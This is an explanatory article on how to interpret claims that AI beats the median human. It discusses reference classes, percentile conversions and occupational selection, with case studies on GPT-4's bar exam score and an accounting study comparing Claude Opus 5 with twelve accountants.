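# Median worker or median adult: human benchmarks for AI and the difficulty of comparing occupations

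## What does it mean to say that AI beats the median human?

A claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system "beats the median human" means that the system does better on some test or piece of work than the person in the middle of a group ranked by performance. Its meaning depends on the group. The median adult has probably never prepared a set of accounts, so a system could be better at this than the median adult but still worse than the median practising accountant.

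A system's reference class is the group we compare it with. The median adult ranks in the middle of all adults, trained or not, on a given skill, while the median worker ranks in the middle of everyone employed in one named occupation.

### Median, mean and percentile

The median is the middle value when a set of values is ordered from lowest to highest. If five people score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 on a test, the median is 30. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, here 40. The score of 100 pulls the mean up but has no effect on the median. A system that scored 35 would beat the median person in this group but fall short of the mean, so "the average human" and "the median human" can be different benchmarks. Published comparisons often use the mean. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) compared AI models with the average score of 12 junior accountants, which was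 about 37%.

A percentile gives the share of a reference class that a given performance exceeds. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percentile Wages*, a US government guide to pay figures, 10% of the workers in an occupation earn less than $11 an hour, 50% less than $20 and 90% less than $29. A worker who earns $29 an hour is at the 90th percentile, and the median wage is $20, the 50th percentile.

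A combined group's percentile cannot be found by averaging the percentiles of its parts. The same guide gives the example of human resources workers, a group of three occupations whose 90th-percentile salaries in 2024 were $126,540, $86,860 and $153,440. The plain average is $122,280, and the average weighted by the size of each occupation is $128,292, but the true figure for the combined group was $128,180. The weighted average is close in this case, where one occupation has 93% of the workers, but it is still wrong because it ignores how widely pay varies within each occupation. Likewise, someone who knew only the median test score of every occupation in a country could not work out the median score of its workers, let alone of its adults.

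### Baselines, tasks and occupations

A human baseline is the measured performance of a sample of people on the same test that an AI system takes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing how close AI has come to the full range of human mental abilities, calls for the people and the system to get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The sample stands in for a larger reference class, so twelve junior accountants, for example, represent junior accountants in general only to the extent that they are typical of the group.

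An occupation is a category of jobs. US statisticians sort workers into occupations by the work they do and their skills, education, training and credentials, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Overview of BLS Statistics by Occupation*. For example, accountants and auditors form one occupation, and janitors and cleaners form another. A task is one unit of work within an occupation, such as reconciling an account.

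Researchers who want a list of tasks usually turn to O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes 923 occupations by their tasks, skills, knowledge and other features. The tasks are listed in O*NET's *Task Statements*, which has 18,838 entries, each tied to exactly one occupation. O*NET calls a task "core" if it scores at least 67% for relevance to the occupation and has a mean importance rating of at least 3.0. The rest are "supplemental".

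O*NET's entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* illustrates its level of detail. It lists 28 tasks, including reconciling records of bank transactions, processing payroll, maintaining inventory records, and general office duties such as filing and answering the telephone. Accountants and auditors have a separate entry. Their tasks include computing taxes owed, reporting on audit findings, and recommending changes in operations to management, according to O*NET's *How do they match*.

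### Which humans?

"The median human" can mean the median member of at least five groups: all adults, all employed people, adults who have the skill in question, people who do the job for a living, and experienced specialists within the job. Suppose an AI system scores 60 out of 100 on a test of preparing year-end accounts. The table shows how it might rank against each group. All the numbers are invented.

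| Reference class | A typical member | Median score | Share of the class that a score of 60 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | A retired waiter | 5 | 98% |
| All employed people | A bus driver | 6 | 97% |
| Adults who have the skill | A shop owner who keeps the shop's books | 50 | 70% |
| People in the job | A practising accountant | 64 | 42% |
| Experienced specialists | An accountant with ten years of year-end work | 78 | 10% |

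The system scores 60 marks in every row, but it beats the median in the first three and loses to it in the last two. The top rows are also less informative than they seem. If 6 adults in every 100 know any bookkeeping, 30% of those 6 score above 60, and nobody else does, then 1.8 adults in 100 outscore the system, which puts it at about the 98th percentile. If 60 of the 100 have jobs, including all 6 bookkeepers, then 1.8 in 60 employed people, or 3%, outscore it, which puts it at the 97th percentile. Both ranks mostly reflect how few people ever learned bookkeeping. A system that scored only 30 would also beat the median in both rows.

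The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* counts 1,579,800 accounting and auditing jobs in the United States in 2024, equal to well under 1% of the number of adults in the country, and lists a bachelor's degree as the typical entry requirement. A sixth benchmark could therefore be the trained median adult, meaning the median adult after the training that the job normally requires. This benchmark is hypothetical, since nobody puts a random sample of adults through an accounting degree and then tests them, but it separates lack of training from lack of aptitude, which the plain median adult benchmark does not.

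The comparison group can also be wider than all adults. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) estimates how likely a random member of the world population would be to answer a given test question correctly. The estimate accounts for the world's age distribution, access to education, what people forget after school and cognitive decline, so it includes young children and people with dementia. Few people have that population in mind when they speak of human level. Its advantage is that it stays the same for every test, whereas ordinary baselines often use whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or the researchers' own collaborators. Romero and colleagues point out that a "human-level" result then depends on the benchmark and on the sample.

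A score on the SAT, an American college entrance test with a top score of 1600, has two percentile ranks. College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* ranks each score against all US students in the last two years of high school and, separately, against students who took the test. Both percentiles count people with the same score as well as those with lower scores. A score of 1200 is at the 81st percentile of all students and the 75th of test takers, while a score of 1010 is at the 50th and 48th, respectively.

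These gaps are modest because the two groups overlap heavily and both consist of teenagers at school. Below a score of about 970 the order reverses, and a score of 800 is at the 14th percentile of all students but the 17th of test takers. The test takers include larger shares of both high scorers and very low scorers. Part of the difference may come from method, since the national figures are based on a research study and the others on actual test results. Still, a narrower reference class is not necessarily harder to beat at every score.

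### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability have known a version of this difficulty since the nineteenth century, when the English logician John Venn considered whether John Smith, a thirty-year-old man with cancer living in India, would survive the year. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 thirty-year-old men survive the year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Each figure is correct for its class, but Smith belongs to all three classes, so his chance of survival could be put at 98, 90 or 20 percent.

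Venn thought the problem was mild when the classes are nested. A narrower class resembles the individual more closely, so he advised narrowing the class as long as enough cases remain for a stable figure. Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century philosopher most associated with the problem, similarly advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

The advice fails when the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn's example was an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Even if we knew that the move harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis, we couldn't tell from those figures how it affects English people with tuberculosis.

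The groups used as human benchmarks can be nested or can partly overlap. Specialist accountants are a subset of accountants, who are a subset of adults. Narrowing the group has the drawback that Venn described, since a researcher can recruit thousands of adults but perhaps only dozens of specialists. Employed people and people who know bookkeeping partly overlap. A retired accountant belongs only to the second group, and a bus driver usually belongs only to the first.

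The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects most accounts of probability, not only Venn's view that probabilities are frequencies in a class. His remedy was to treat every probability as conditional. On this view, Smith has one probability of survival given that he has cancer and another given that he is thirty, but no unconditional probability of survival. Hájek conceded that someone who has to act still needs to know which condition to use. More recently, *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual.

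Hájek's remedy applies well to claims about AI, since "beats the median" is incomplete without the name of a group, just as "is taller than" is incomplete without something to compare against. His advice to narrow the class is less useful here. John Smith belongs to each of his classes, so it makes sense to look for the one that fits him best, but an AI system belongs to none of the groups it is compared with. The choice of group therefore has to depend on the purpose of the comparison. An employer considering giving an accountant's work to a machine needs to know how the machine compares with accountants. For a person who cannot afford an accountant and would otherwise fill in the tax return alone, the median adult is the more useful benchmark.

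Reference class forecasting is a separate method that predicts how a planned project will turn out from the record of similar past projects. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

### What else the claim leaves open

The claim that AI "beats the median human" is still ambiguous after the group of humans has been specified. *Human-Level AI* (2014, last revised in 2022), a page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, lists several things that "human-level" leaves undecided, and nearly all of them also apply to "beats the median human".

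It is unclear which human abilities count, and how many of them a machine must have. A common requirement is that it have a person's economically valuable skills, though sometimes people mean something much narrower, such as the ability to do AI research. Hardly anyone requires it to look like a person. Requiring machines to beat humans at every economically useful skill sets the bar too high. AI Impacts gives the example of waiting tables, where AI could not fully compete if a few customers insisted on human waiters, yet this would make little difference. If a bookkeeping clerk's job has 28 tasks, one has to decide whether a system that handles 25 of them has passed, and whether it matters which three are missing.

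Human-level quality is hard to define. AI Impacts gives the example of AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving haircuts that are far cheaper but slightly worse in some respects. If this AI does not count as human-level, machines could replace all human workers without reaching human level. If it does count, it is unclear which machines to exclude, because buyers already prefer the output of many ordinary machines to anything a person could make by hand. Since the AI would take all the work despite ranking below the median hairdresser on quality, a low rank in a quality test is weak evidence that a job is safe.

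The meaning of "human-level" also depends on cost. A system that costs ten billion dollars a year to do one person's work is human-level in one sense but useless to an employer. AI Impacts therefore distinguishes human level at any cost from human level at human cost. The first matters for questions such as whether an AI system might acquire resources by illicit means, while the second matters for jobs and economic growth. Availability also matters, because a system may exist in a laboratory but not be for sale.

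How hard people are to beat also depends on the conditions under which they worked. An accountant with twenty minutes and no reference books is easier to beat than the same accountant with a day, a spreadsheet and the tax code. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how many people took the baseline test, how much time they had and what resources they could use. Developers who describe the participants as experts must also give their field. They must report any important differences between the human and AI tests, and justify summarizing the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure they use for the model, so they may have to justify using the median.

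AI Impacts' list has no entry on which humans the machine has to match, although the choice changes another of its conclusions. AI Impacts observes that people's skills vary, so a machine at least as good as a human at every skill would be far better at many of them, and "human-level" AI would in practice be superhuman. How demanding that standard is depends on the human. Most adults have no training in accounting, surgery or welding, so a machine would need only a beginner's grasp of each to match the median adult, but it would have to work at a professional standard to match the median worker in every occupation.

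## How far is the median worker in a job from the median adult?

The distance depends on the job and on the skill. For surgery or computer programming it is enormous, because most adults cannot do the work at all. For general abilities such as numeracy and verbal reasoning it is much smaller. Most occupations have an average within about one standard deviation of the average for all adults, and in some the median worker scores below the median adult. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the mean.)

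The gap exists because people choose jobs they are good at, employers and licensing bodies select among the applicants, and those who get in then learn from training and practice.

### Choosing, hiring and learning

The economist A. D. Roy described the first process in 1951 with a village whose people can either hunt rabbits or fish for trout. Each villager has some skill at both and takes up whichever pays better. Suppose that the two skills are unrelated, vary equally and pay equally well, so that the hunters are the villagers who hunt better than they fish. Any hunter whose hunting skill is below a given level must then have fishing skill below it too. The share of hunters below that level is therefore the square of the share of all villagers below it. Since 0.71 squared is about 0.5, the median hunter is at the 71st percentile of all villagers in hunting skill. With ten such trades,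 the median worker in each would be at the 93rd percentile. These gaps come entirely from villagers' choice of trade, without any training or selection by employers.

In practice, people who are good at one skill tend to be good at others, which shrinks the effect and can reverse it. In Roy's village rabbits are easy to catch and trout are hard, so skill makes more difference to a fisher's income than to a hunter's. If good hunters also tend to be good fishers, the people who are best at both go fishing, and those who keep hunting can be worse at it than the average villager. Under Roy's assumptions this happens when ρ × s(fishing) is greater than s(hunting), where ρ is the correlation between the two skills and each s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of what villagers could earn in that trade. A correlation of 0.6 is enough if s(fishing) is twice s(hunting). The median worker can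 therefore be worse than the median adult at the job's own skill if other jobs reward the same talent more.

People also keep sorting themselves after their first job. *(Not just) Intelligence stratifies the occupational hierarchy* (Wolfram, 2023) reviews evidence that workers whose abilities match their job poorly tend to move to one that fits better. Those who score higher on intelligence tests tend to move into better-paid work, and those who score lower into worse-paid work.

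Employers select too, but they cannot see skill directly, so they rely on noisy signals such as degrees, interviews and tests. HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, a summary of work by the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues, reports that job performance has a correlation of 0.31 with scores on cognitive ability tests and 0.40 with scores on job knowledge tests. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) If an employer hires the best-scoring sixth of applicants, their average performance will exceed that of all applicants by about 1.5 standard deviations times the correlation, which is just under half a standard deviation for the cognitive test and 0.6 for the knowledge test. That is a useful gain for the employer, but it leaves a lot of overlap in performance between the people hired and the people rejected.

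About a third of workers in rich countries also have qualifications, skills or a field of study that do not match their job, according to *Outcomes of investment in skills*, an OECD chapter on the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which tested representative samples of adults. Licensing differs from hiring because it sets a minimum standard and gives no advantage to people far above it.

Training and practice are the third source, and they improve even general skills. *A decade later*, an analysis by the English education research charity NFER, followed one generation through two rounds of the OECD survey. People in England who were 16 to 24 in 2012 averaged 256 points in numeracy that year and 280 in 2023, when they were roughly 25 to 34, a gain of about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Each round tested a different sample, so migration may account for part of the gain. The figures also do not separate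 what people learned at work from what they learned at university or simply by getting older.

A test meant to measure general ability can also pick up knowledge specific to one job. One of Wolfram's five tests asked people to name as many animals as they could in a minute. Veterinarians beat every other occupation by so much that Wolfram removed them from the sample. Their training is the obvious explanation, though people who already know a lot about animals are probably also more likely to become vets.

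### Converting one percentile into the other

Suppose that skill at some job is normally distributed, with a median of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among adults, and a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 among people who do the job. A system that scores 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the median adult, at about the 69th percentile of adults. It is also 0.5 below the median worker, which is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 of the workers' standard deviations, so it is at about the 27th percentile of workers.

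| System's score | Percentile among adults | Percentile among workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (median adult) | 50th | 11th |
| 0.5 | 69th | 27th |
| 1.0 (median worker) | 84th | 50th |
| 1.5 | 93rd | 73rd |
| 2.0 | 98th | 89th |

To match the median worker, the system has to reach the 84th percentile of adults. A system between the 50th and 84th percentiles, where about a third of adults fall, scores above the median adult but below the median worker. Still, 11% of the workers score below the median adult.

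The same steps work for other numbers. If workers have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, a worker *z* standard deviations above that mean has a score of *m* + *sz*, and a table of the normal distribution gives the share of adults below that score. For the median worker *z* is 0, so only *m* matters. If *m* were 0.5, the median worker would be at the 69th percentile of adults, and if it were 2, at the 98th.

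The conversion requires scores for both groups on the same test. Such data are plentiful for general abilities but scarce for job-specific skills, because few researchers have a reason to give, for example, a bookkeeping exam to people who aren't bookkeepers.

### What the data show for general abilities

The simplest comparison is between employed people and all adults, and for numeracy the two are almost the same benchmark. OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives an average numeracy score of 263 for adults aged 16 to 65. Among people aged 25 to 65 who have finished their education, the OECD averages are 270 for the employed, 247 for the unemployed and 234 for those outside the labour force. The standard deviation is 58 points, so the average employed person scores only about 0.12 standard deviations above the average adult, or near the 55th percentile,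 though the age ranges differ slightly.

Differences between kinds of work are larger. NFER's *Key insights from the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) in England* reports that people in professional, scientific and technical industries had the highest average scores in literacy, numeracy and problem solving in the 2023 round. But an industry is a looser grouping than an occupation. For example, a law firm's receptionist belongs to the same industry as its lawyers.

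Much more detailed figures exist from the Second World War, when the US Army gave recruits the Army General Classification Test, which mainly measured verbal and numerical ability. *Relationship Between Main Civilian Occupation and Army General Classification Test Standard Score* (1945) compares the scores of white enlisted men from more than 200 civilian occupations, using a random sample of about 2% of the Army in June 1944. The last column of the table below shows where the median man in the whole sample, who scored 105, would rank in each occupation.

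| Civilian occupation | Median score | 10th to 90th percentile | Rank of a man who scores 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 129 | 114 to 143 | Bottom tenth |
| Teacher | 124 | 110 to 140 | Bottom tenth |
| Bookkeeper | 122 | 108 to 138 | Bottom tenth |
| Sales clerk | 109 | 82 to 128 | Between the 25th and 50th percentiles |
| Heavy truck driver | 98 | 71 to 120 | Between the 50th and 75th percentiles |
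| Labourer | 93 | 65 to 119 | Between the 50th and 75th percentiles |
| All white enlisted men | 105 | 73 to 127 | 50th percentile |

The median accountant scored higher than 90% of all the men. A system that scored just above the median man on this test would still have scored below nine in ten accountants, but above most truck drivers and labourers.

The occupations still overlapped a great deal. Accountants had the highest median and lumberjacks the lowest, yet the top tenth of lumberjacks scored at least 116, while the bottom tenth of accountants scored 114 or less. A man with a score of 100, slightly below the overall median, would have been in the bottom tenth of only 18 of the roughly 170 occupations with enough men for a full comparison, and in the top tenth of none.

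The 10th-percentile score varied almost twice as much between occupations as the 90th-percentile score. The report's explanation is that many jobs require a minimum level of ability but none has a maximum. Many able men worked as labourers, but very few low scorers worked as accountants. Scores therefore varied less within occupations that had higher medians. The middle half of accountants scored from 121 to 136, a range of 15 points, while the middle half of labourers scored from 76 to 108, a range of 32 points.

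These men were not a representative sample of American workers, let alone of adults. The data exclude women, Black soldiers, officers, and men whom the Army had rejected or deferred because of their jobs. These omissions affected professional occupations most, because many of their members were officers. Clerical errors also affected the data. The men listed as continuity writers, a scriptwriting job, scored so low that they were probably labourers whose occupation code had been entered as 490 instead of 590.

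Region made a large difference within occupations. Northern labourers had a median of 96 and southern labourers 79. This 17-point gap was larger than the 14-point gap between northern labourers and northern sales clerks, so "the median labourer" was an ambiguous benchmark.

Wolfram's figures are newer and more representative. About 29,000 people with a recorded occupation took five short tests between 2011 and 2013 as part of a large British household survey. Wolfram combined the results into one score with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, then estimated the mean for each of 360 occupations. These means ranged from 87, for people who pack, bottle and can goods, to 114, for physical scientists. If scores are normally distributed, that range runs from about the 19th to the 82nd percentile of adults. Even the top occupation's mean is slightly below the 84th percentile from the worked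 example.

Occupation accounted for 24% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in Wolfram's scores. Across workers, the standard deviation of their occupations' average scores is therefore about half that of their individual scores, since the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. The remaining 76% of the variance is among people in the same occupation, so the typical standard deviation within an occupation is about 0.87 times that among all workers, not far from the 0.8 in the worked example.

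The estimates for rare occupations warrant some caution. A fifth of the occupations had fewer than about 17 respondents, so Wolfram combined their scores with O*NET's expert ratings of the abilities, skills, knowledge and interests each job involves. The fewer respondents an occupation had, the more its estimate depends on these ratings. This makes the ranking more stable, but it also makes agreement with common sense weaker evidence that the ranking is accurate.

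Earlier estimates of the share of variance associated with occupation range from 18% to 51%. The highest comes from the wartime data on enlisted men, and the lowest from people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Wolfram suggests several reasons for the differences, including unrepresentative samples, differences between Britain and the United States, and changes in the kinds of jobs people do. Scores are less spread out in high-scoring occupations, but this pattern is stronger in the army report, where the correlation between an occupation's average and its spread was −0.80, than in the British data, where it was −0.28.

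People who apply for the same job are somewhat more alike in mental ability than applicants in general, even before the employer rejects anyone. *Job-Specific Applicant Pools and National Norms for Cognitive Ability Tests* (Sackett and Ostgaard, 1994) compared applicants for 80 jobs with a large sample of applicants for many jobs, using scores on the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a short test of general mental ability. Except in the simplest jobs, the standard deviation of scores among applicants for one job was on average 10% smaller than in the broad sample. For 90% of the jobs, it was within 20% of the broad figure.

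A later analysis, *Naturally Occurring Selection* (2019), used the same test and found applicant pools considerably more uniform than Sackett and Ostgaard had, so 10% may be too low. Personality seems to have less effect on who applies. *Job-specific applicant pools and national norms for personality scales* reports that applicants for 111 jobs varied only about 4% less than a national sample of applicants.

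Two features of this research limit what we can learn from it about the median worker. The broad samples consisted of job applicants, who are already a selected group of adults. The research also compared only how much the groups varied, not their averages. Basketball players, for example, could vary in height almost as much as the general population and still be much taller on average.

A gap on a general test is also a poor guide to the gap in skill at the job. A 2021 study in the *British Medical Journal* found almost no difference in cognitive ability between neurosurgeons, aerospace engineers and the general population. Wolfram suspects that this is because the sample contained too many people with degrees. Even if the result is correct, it does not mean that the median adult is nearly as good at brain surgery as the median neurosurgeon.

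### Skills that few adults have, and skills that nearly all have

When fewer than half of adults have a skill at all, as with bookkeeping, the median adult scores zero or close to it, so almost any AI system can beat that score.

Suppose that 2 adults in 100 can program. A system that can write a line or two of working code, but is worse than all of them, is at the 98th percentile of adults. The median programmer is at the 99th, and a system that beats nine programmers in ten is at the 99.8th. The range from beginner to near-expert therefore spans less than two percentile points. The range is even narrower for surgery, because surgeons are rarer. The conversion in the worked example fails for skills like these because most adults score zero and only a few score higher, so the scores don't follow a bell curve.

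Small changes in how common a skill is can then move the benchmark abruptly. If the share of adults who can drive rises from 45% to 60%, the median adult goes from being unable to drive to being at about the 17th percentile of drivers. The 40% who cannot drive rank lowest, so the median adult comes just above the weakest 10 of the 60 drivers in every 100 adults. A system whose ability stayed the same could therefore stop beating the median adult because more people had learned to drive.

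By contrast, the two medians are close in jobs that almost anyone can enter and that depend on abilities almost everyone uses. The median sales clerk in the army data scored 109, only 4 points above the median for all the men. For general abilities in such a job, it makes little difference which median a system has to beat. For labourers, the median adult may even be the harder benchmark, because people who could do better-paid work have usually taken it.

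But the medians coincide only for the general skill. A new sales clerk may be as good with numbers as their coworkers but does not yet know the stock, the till or the regular customers. The median adult would do badly on a test of those things, though a few weeks on the job would probably close most of the gap.

### The trained median adult

The trained median adult is the median adult after the training that the job normally requires. The gap between the median adult and the trained median adult is the effect of training. The remaining gap, between the trained median adult and the median worker, reflects selection and the experience that workers gain after they qualify.

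The worked example shows why we cannot infer the size of each part from percentiles alone. Suppose an entrance exam has a correlation of 0.67 with skill at the job, and only the top-scoring 17% of adults get in. If the job teaches them nothing, their skill will still have a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.8. The median adult would gain nothing from the training either, so the trained median adult would score 0, and a system that scored 0.5 would beat this benchmark.

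Suppose instead that the job takes people at random and trains them well. Their average rises from 0 to 1, and the spread shrinks to 0.8 because the weakest learn the most. The trained median adult scores 1, and the same system scores lower. Workers and adults have the same means and spreads as in the first case, so the table of percentiles is also the same. The table therefore can't distinguish a job at which most people could learn to beat the system, as here, from one at which most could never match it, as in the first case.

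Real jobs presumably fall between these extremes, though some may fall outside them. If better-paid work draws the most able people away from a job, as in Roy's account of hunting, a trained median adult could do that job better than the median worker.

The benchmark needs a more exact definition before anyone could measure it. Researchers could train the adult who ranked in the middle beforehand, or train everyone and take the middle person afterwards. These methods give different answers if training changes how people rank, and the second is easier to carry out with a random sample. The sample would have to include people who fail or drop out, because those who finish are a selected group. "The training that the job normally requires" is also ambiguous. An accounting degree takes a few years, but the median accountant has practised for much longer, so a newly trained adult could be behind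 just from lack of experience.

Tests taken before people start work are one way to separate selection from training. Fortune (2023) describes a study of 59,387 Swedish men who took an intelligence test at 18 or 19 for compulsory military service. The researchers compared their scores with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Because the men took the test before most of their training and careers, a link between scores and earnings cannot come from the job's effect on the score. The study left out women and immigrants, and the researchers thought family resources or luck explained extreme success better than ability did. It also measured earnings, which are only a rough guide to occupation.

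The Wisconsin data are more relevant to the question because they link school intelligence tests to later occupations. In the figures that Wolfram cites, occupation accounts for 22% of the variance in ability for the graduates' first jobs and 19% for the jobs they held in the early 1990s. Wolfram's own figure, from tests of people who were mostly well into their careers, is 24%. If some occupations raised general ability much more than others, we would expect occupation to account for a clearly larger share of the variance when people are tested later. The samples are too different for a precise comparison, and the Wisconsin one excludes people who never finished high school. Still, the figures suggest that differences in general ability between occupations come mostly from selection, including selection through schooling. Wolfram reaches a similar view from studies that found only small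 effects of occupation on intelligence over time.

The army report supports the same conclusion. It compared each occupation's median with the median of the men who had at least three years' experience in it. The two sets of medians had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by three points or more in only 35 occupations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experienced men were also counted in the occupation's overall median, and anyone who had left the occupation early was missing from the experienced group.

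None of this settles the question for skill at the job itself. Three years of welding practice would hardly change a welder's score on a test of vocabulary and arithmetic, however much their welding improved. To measure how training affects job skill, researchers would need to test people on the job's own tasks before and after training, and compare them with a group that wasn't trained. A training course with more applicants than places could provide that group if it chose among applicants by lottery. Comparing applicants who barely passed an entrance exam with those who barely failed would work similarly. But both methods would measure the effect of training on people who wanted the job, and the trained median adult may not want it. An army that assigned conscripts to trades at random would provide a closer estimate for that adult.

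Training must account for a large part of the gap in surgery, because even the most gifted person cannot operate without it. But comparing practising surgeons with untrained adults does not show how good the median adult would become with training. They might become nearly as good as the median surgeon, or they might never be able to operate safely without supervision.

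## Which people have AI systems been tested against?

Researchers have compared AI systems with law graduates, accountants, forecasters, AI researchers and people who take paid surveys online. None of these groups was a random sample of all adults or of everyone in an occupation, so the results do not directly show how a system ranks against the median adult or the median worker. In several cases, choosing different people or summarizing their scores differently would have reversed the conclusion.

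### GPT-4 and the bar exam

An example from 2023 shows the effect of the comparison group alone, because the group changed while the system's score stayed the same. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers.

The body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. GPT-4's score of 298 is near the 90th percentile in a chart from Illinois, which then had a similar exam, but the chart covers the February sitting. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. The table shows roughly where the same score ranks in other groups.

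| Comparison group | Overall | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, mostly repeating the exam | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| All July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time July takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time July takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of the first group but slightly below the median of the last, and its essays scored higher than those of only about one in seven of the people who passed. The bottom two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a normal distribution and vary as much among first-time takers as among all July takers. The essay percentiles are less certain than the others because of problems with the grading of GPT-4's essays.

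Even the last row does not show how GPT-4 compared with the median lawyer. People who have just passed the bar exam recently spent a lot of time preparing for it. A lawyer with twenty years of practice knows far more about legal work but might do worse on the exam.

### Twelve accountants

The human sample was much smaller in Barton's accounting study, which Mercor published in October 2026. Mercor recruits people to help train and test AI models, and it sells evaluation data. It hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

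Twelve licensed accountants worked through four scenarios based on the month-end close, when a company checks and finalizes its accounts for the month. In each, they had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Barton had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants. But the best models got everything right on their own, which left no room for improvement, so Barton instead compared the models with accountants working without AI.

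The accountants averaged about 37%, with individual results from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. It cost $0.21 per marking criterion met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants, or 49 times as much, if their time is priced at the US median wage for accountants.

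Barton calls the participants junior, although they averaged about five and a half years of experience. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The actual average was closer to the junior figure, but both figures were guesses. If a licence and five years of work make someone a mid-level accountant, the participants did much worse than expected.

Claude Opus 5 scored higher than expected of either a junior or a mid-level accountant, so the choice of label doesn't affect whether it outperformed the human benchmark. The label would matter for a model that scored 45%, which is above the score expected of a junior accountant but below that expected of a mid-level one. Using the best human result instead of the average would also change whether some models outperformed the benchmark. OpenAI's o3 overtook the accountants' average in spring 2025. Its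 successor, GPT-5, scored about 69%, which is far above the average but below the best individual result.

The low human scores partly reflect the design of the tasks, which Mercor originally wrote to defeat AI models. The tasks included realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that built on one another, so overlooking a single number could ruin the score. Participants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. One author told Barton that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results." An accountant who closes the same company's books every month would probably spot many of these requirements.

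Barton acknowledges that the tasks mainly tested searching through files, attending to detail and following instructions closely, which are what models do best. The tasks did not test communicating with clients, working out which questions to ask, or building up knowledge of a business. The results therefore show that Claude Opus 5 was better than these accountants at one kind of accounting work, when the accountants worked alone in unfamiliar files.

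The four scenarios were simplified versions of tasks from *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark that Mercor built with the finance software company Ramp. The full versions are harder for models. When the benchmark came out in July 2026, the best model met 56.4% of the marking criteria on a typical attempt, according to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*. Even with eight attempts at each task, no model fully solved more than 21.5% of them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon now leads Mercor's leaderboard, *APEX Benchmarks*, with 71.5%.

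A test's maximum score is a poor substitute for a human baseline, so these scores do not show that the models are worse than accountants. The July announcement described 56.4% as just over half of the work a professional would complete, which implies that a professional would score 100%. But Barton's accountants later averaged 37% on the simplified versions. Barton also says some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and that one person could not complete them without similar time and help.

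Mercor has a commercial interest in how people read the study. Barton concludes that benchmarks should move towards tasks that were formerly impossible or too expensive. Such tasks take teams of experts to write, and Mercor's business is supplying those experts. This interest is a reason for another organization to repeat the study with accountants it recruited itself, though it does not make the scores wrong.

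### Is a small sample enough?

Twelve people is a small sample, but the margin is so large that chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Suppose a system outperforms a share *p* of all accountants, and researchers choose *n* accountants at random. The chance that the system outperforms all of them is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is one-half, this chance is 1 in 32 for five accountants and 1 in 4,096 for twelve.

Claude Opus 5 beat all twelve accountants. If they had been a random sample, we could say with 95% confidence that it outperforms at least 78% of accountants on these tasks, since 0.78 to the power of 12 is about 0.05. A random sample of twelve is therefore large enough to show that a system beats the median accountant, but not that it beats nine in ten, because a system that beat only eight in ten would still win all twelve comparisons about 7% of the time.

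But the calculation assumes random selection, and Mercor hired its participants. Suppose that everyone willing to do such work comes from the weaker half of the profession. Twelve wins would then show only that the system outperforms 78% of that half, or 39% of all accountants. Recruiting more people in the same way would not solve the problem, because even 1,000 wins out of 1,000 would show only that the system beats almost everyone in the weaker half, or just under 50% of all accountants. The participants may instead have been better than the typical accountant, since all of them were licensed and many accountants are not.

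Claude Opus 5 scored 100%, so a better group of accountants could at most have tied with it on accuracy. This makes the choice of people less important here. The main doubts about the result concern the tasks and the working conditions.

The sample matters much more for a model with a middling score. Suppose the accountants' individual averages had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Even if the twelve accountants were a random sample, the 95% margin of error for their average would be about 16 points, so the average for all accountants could be anywhere from 21% to 53%. We could not be confident that a model scoring 45% was better than the average accountant.

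### The best of a few experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a more demanding human baseline. It tests skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results in AI research, using eight tasks such as selecting data to train a language model. The person or model being tested proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent writes the code and runs them. Each person or model gets the same coding agent, up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip, and up to 120 hours in total.

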